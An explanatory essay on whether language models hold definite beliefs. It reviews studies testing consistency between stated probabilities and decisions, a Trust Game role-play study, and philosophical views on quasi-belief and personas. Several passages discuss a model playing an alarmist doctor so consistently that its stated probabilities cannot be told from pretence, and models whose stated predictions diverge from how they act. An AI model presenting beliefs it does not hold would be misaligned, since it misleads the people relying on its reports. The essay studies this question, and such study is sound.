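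An observer could apply the indeterminacy test to details that neither the developers nor the evidence has settled. *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that most companies specified how the assistant should behave and left the model to infer what kind of person would behave that way. The historical study's training material included the question "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" The model writing as Darwin chose the damp vegetation of the Brazilian forests, which the real Darwin had visited. An assistant has no childhood or voyage to draw on. If it answers the same question by describing its grandmother's kitchen, it is filling a gap in the character, but if it replies that it has no such memory, it is treating the question as one about what it really is.

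## Whether a model's answers fit a single belief

An assistant asked about a childhood smell may invent a grandmother's kitchen one time and a seaside hotel the next. Its opinions on serious matters could be just as unsettled. Suppose a doctor asks a language model how likely it is that a 70-year-old man has kidney disease, and it answers one in ten. If it would also have chosen "likely" from a list of options and accepted an even bet that he was ill, there may be no fact about how likely it thinks the disease is.

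This is a version of the indeterminacy test applied to the model's own belief. Researchers can ask the model the question in many ways and see whether its replies fit together, without needing to ask whether anyone accepts that the question has no answer. Being unsure is different from having no definite belief. A model that consistently treats the man's chance of being ill as fifty-fifty has a definite degree of belief that he is ill, which is one half.

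### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried this with nine models on three kinds of problem. In the first, a model read a real person's details from an American health survey and judged whether that person had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

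There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked how likely something was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a range of probabilities. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these asked for the decision directly, and the other 12 used four thresholds, each worded in three ways.

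Three prompts expressed the same threshold of one third in different ways. In the first, the rule was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. In the second, missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third was a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one point if not. Anyone who cares only about the average result should give the same answer to all three.

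For each case, Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number, *z*, that would account for all the answers. They estimated *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions on cases they had not used to fit their formulas.

### From a belief to a decision

A degree of belief predicts a decision only with the help of a rule that connects the two. One rule they used is

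log-odds of acting = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)], where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Here *z* is the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, and τ is the threshold at which the instructions call for screening. A positive α means the model generally leans towards acting. A larger β makes the chance of acting rise more sharply as *z* passes τ.

Suppose α = 0, β = 4 and *z* = 0.6. The odds that the patient is ill are then 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A threshold of one third corresponds to odds of 0.5, so the model's odds are three times what the instructions require. The rule raises this ratio to the power β, so the odds of acting are 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the chance of acting is about 0.99. A threshold of three quarters corresponds to odds of 3, so the ratio is one half, the odds of acting are 1 to 16, and the chance of acting is about 0.06.

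| Chance of acting when α = 0 and *z* = 0.6 | τ = 1/3 | τ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

With the smaller β, the model has the same belief but acts on it less reliably. The column for three quarters is only an illustration, because the study's thresholds were 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent. The results therefore don't show what models do when they should act only if nearly certain.

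### How well one number did

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, counting only pairs of cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

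A model could score well on these figures while ignoring the threshold in its instructions, as long as it ignored it consistently, because Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate leaning and slope to each decision question. The rule with τ in it is stricter, because α and β have to be the same for every wording. The researchers fitted this rule to two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third, and did the same with the three kinds of problem. The strongest models remained highly predictable, but the weaker ones became much less so.

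Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one, which made almost no difference to the predictions. If the models had held one opinion for reporting and another for acting, the second number should have improved the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full set of answers.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. A model that puts the chance of illness at 0.6 and refuses to risk one point to gain two is turning down an average gain of 0.8 points. But people who dislike gambling do this too, and they may still have a definite view of how likely the outcome is. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though the models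 don't always turn those beliefs into decisions as instructed. A model's failure to decide as instructed is therefore weak evidence that it has no definite opinion.

### Characters who don't behave as predicted

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between what models said and what they did. The researchers used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to give back. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust or the amount people send. The models then played the first player as 50 different characters.

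A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the groups in the right order, from most to least generous. The median over nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B ranked the age groups in the exact reverse of the order its own characters produced. Explaining the game before asking for predictions did not help. Reminding the models of their predictions before they played raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Llama and from 0.4 to 1 for the smaller one, but Gemma's fell from 0.4 to about zero.

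In a second experiment, the models forecast what a single character would send in each of six rounds, against a partner who always returned the same sum if he could. Most of their forecasts got worse with each later round.

The choice of models probably explains part of the conflict with the kidney results. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and Smolin and Wilder found that less capable models are less consistent. Mannekote and colleagues themselves suggest that models trained to reason at length might do better.

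The measures differ too. Smolin and Wilder used several hundred cases to learn how each model's opinions relate to its decisions, so a consistent mismatch between the two barely lowered the main scores. Mannekote and colleagues compared predictions directly with behaviour. They also ranked small numbers of groups, so a trait with only two values, such as whether someone is a US citizen, can score only 1 or −1.

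The most important difference is the task. All 16 questions about a patient concern the same man and come with the same facts about him, whereas in the Trust Game a model first generalises about people and then acts as one of them. A doctor with a firm opinion about her patient might still be bad at predicting how she would play a game for money, let alone how she would play it while pretending to be somebody else.

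The Trust Game results are still some evidence about belief. If factual beliefs govern what people imagine, as Van Leeuwen argues, a model that believed older people were more generous should make its older characters more generous. If it doesn't, its prediction seems to be an answer it produces when asked, with little influence on anything else.

### What a consistent actor could do

Suppose an experimenter tells a model to play an alarmist doctor. If asked about the 70-year-old, the model might put the probability of disease at 0.8, choose "very likely", recommend screening and accept every bet. A single probability would fit all these answers, even if the model represented the disease as unlikely. A good fit is evidence against indeterminacy, but it can't show whether the model believes what it says or is playing a part consistently.

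The bets don't help distinguish pretence from belief, because the points were imaginary and so a pretender had no reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues asked questions where a wrong answer would have hurt someone, and these were better suited to exposing pretence.

A spreadsheet's answers could also fit a single number. It could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age, weight and medical history, then work out all 16 answers from that risk. Each prompt in the study contained the patient's full profile, so a model could have worked out the probability afresh each time. Its consistency shows that it reaches the same judgement from the same facts, but not that it keeps an opinion about the patient between prompts. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter standard from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, under which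 an internal state must meet several conditions, including coherence, to represent a belief.

### Interpretationism and quasi-belief

Other philosophers, such as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This view, called interpretationism, is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view doesn't require consciousness or any particular kind of inner state.

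If interpretationists are right, Smolin and Wilder's results come close to showing directly that the strongest models have beliefs about patients and werewolves. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein had earlier found the evidence indecisive on whether models behave stably enough. The new results strengthen the case, but only for single decisions about questions with two possible answers.

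The spreadsheet is awkward for interpretationists because its answers are predictable too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version of the view, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough, from one that adds further conditions. Dennett's condition, meant to exclude things like thermometers, is that attributing beliefs to a thing must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. The spreadsheet fails this condition because anyone who reads its formula can predict every answer without mentioning beliefs. Nobody can predict a language model's medical advice by reading its billions of weights.

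If "better" in the condition means better for us, a model might lose its beliefs when researchers found an easier way to predict it, which would be odd. Dennett could reply that the pattern in the model's behaviour would still be there.

Chalmers sets this dispute aside by speaking only of "quasi-beliefs". People who disagree about whether models have minds can then agree that a model quasi-believes the patient is healthy, and discuss what it will recommend.

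Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. The 16 questions help with this objection, because ELIZA would have had no consistent answer about the patient. The more varied the behaviour a quasi-belief has to explain, the fewer simple programs will have one.

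Congdon also thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and that seems right. The term "quasi-belief" doesn't help to detect pretence either. While the model plays the alarmist doctor, its behaviour fits the belief that the patient is ill, so something quasi-believes it.

### The model, the conversation or the persona

At the same moment, the same model, acting as an ordinary assistant, may be telling another user that a man with an identical profile is probably healthy. If so, it is hard to say what the model as a whole believes about such patients. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to something smaller, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation.

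*Where is the Mind?* explains why he doesn't attribute them to the hardware. Successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server may be handling many other conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which many machines around the world maintain for a single customer.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model continued from. This share doesn't show how large the variation was. If all the answers had fallen between 0.58 and 0.62, the choice of reasoning would have mattered very little in practice.

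They also predicted a model's decisions from the probabilities it gave, and its probabilities from its decisions, both when the two answers followed the same piece of reasoning and when they followed different ones. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped with prediction, so some of the opinion seems to belong to the model. But answers that followed the same reasoning usually gave better predictions, sometimes much better. The rest of the opinion apparently forms during the conversation, much as Maja partly made up her mind about emigrating when her friends asked her.

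It is less clear what connects one step of a conversation to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little does except the transcript and the model's weights, so the lasting partner users seem to be talking to is an illusion. *Where is the Mind?* replies that a model also stores internal results from earlier text and uses them as it writes. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line that ended with that word.

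If a company's system switched to another model halfway through that line, the new model would receive the words but not the plan, and might choose a different rhyme. Chalmers would say the same entity continues through the switch, whereas *Where is the Mind?* counts two minds. The disagreement matters to the patient only if the first model has formed an opinion it hasn't yet written down, since the second model can read everything else.

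A belief might also belong to a persona. Long conversations about a model's own experience can turn the assistant into a character that claims to be conscious. *Where is the Mind?* describes a small experiment that took such a conversation with Qwen3 32B and moved the stored internal results from the model's earlier replies towards the ordinary assistant, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model".

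On one view, a conversation that changes character like this contains two minds, one after the other. But the second has access to everything the first concluded. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, also kept his memories, and most people regard him as one man throughout. On another view, a single persona exists across all the conversations in which it appears.

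*Where is the Mind?* also cites work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a model's internal signal for truth can change with its persona. In the study of Darwin and the other historical figures, by contrast, prompts and light training left most of the model's representation of modern facts in place. Whether a persona changes what the model represents as true may depend on how deeply the model has taken on that persona.

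Smolin and Wilder's method could help here, although they didn't use it to compare personas. An experimenter could put the 16 questions about each patient to an alarmist doctor, a complacent doctor and the ordinary assistant, all played by one model. Each persona's answers might fit a single number, but that number might differ between personas. The experimenter could then end the role-play, tell the model that a real clinic will act on its next reply, and ask again. If the alarmist's number falls from 0.8 to the assistant's 0.1 without any new evidence about the patient, the higher figure was probably only part of the role.
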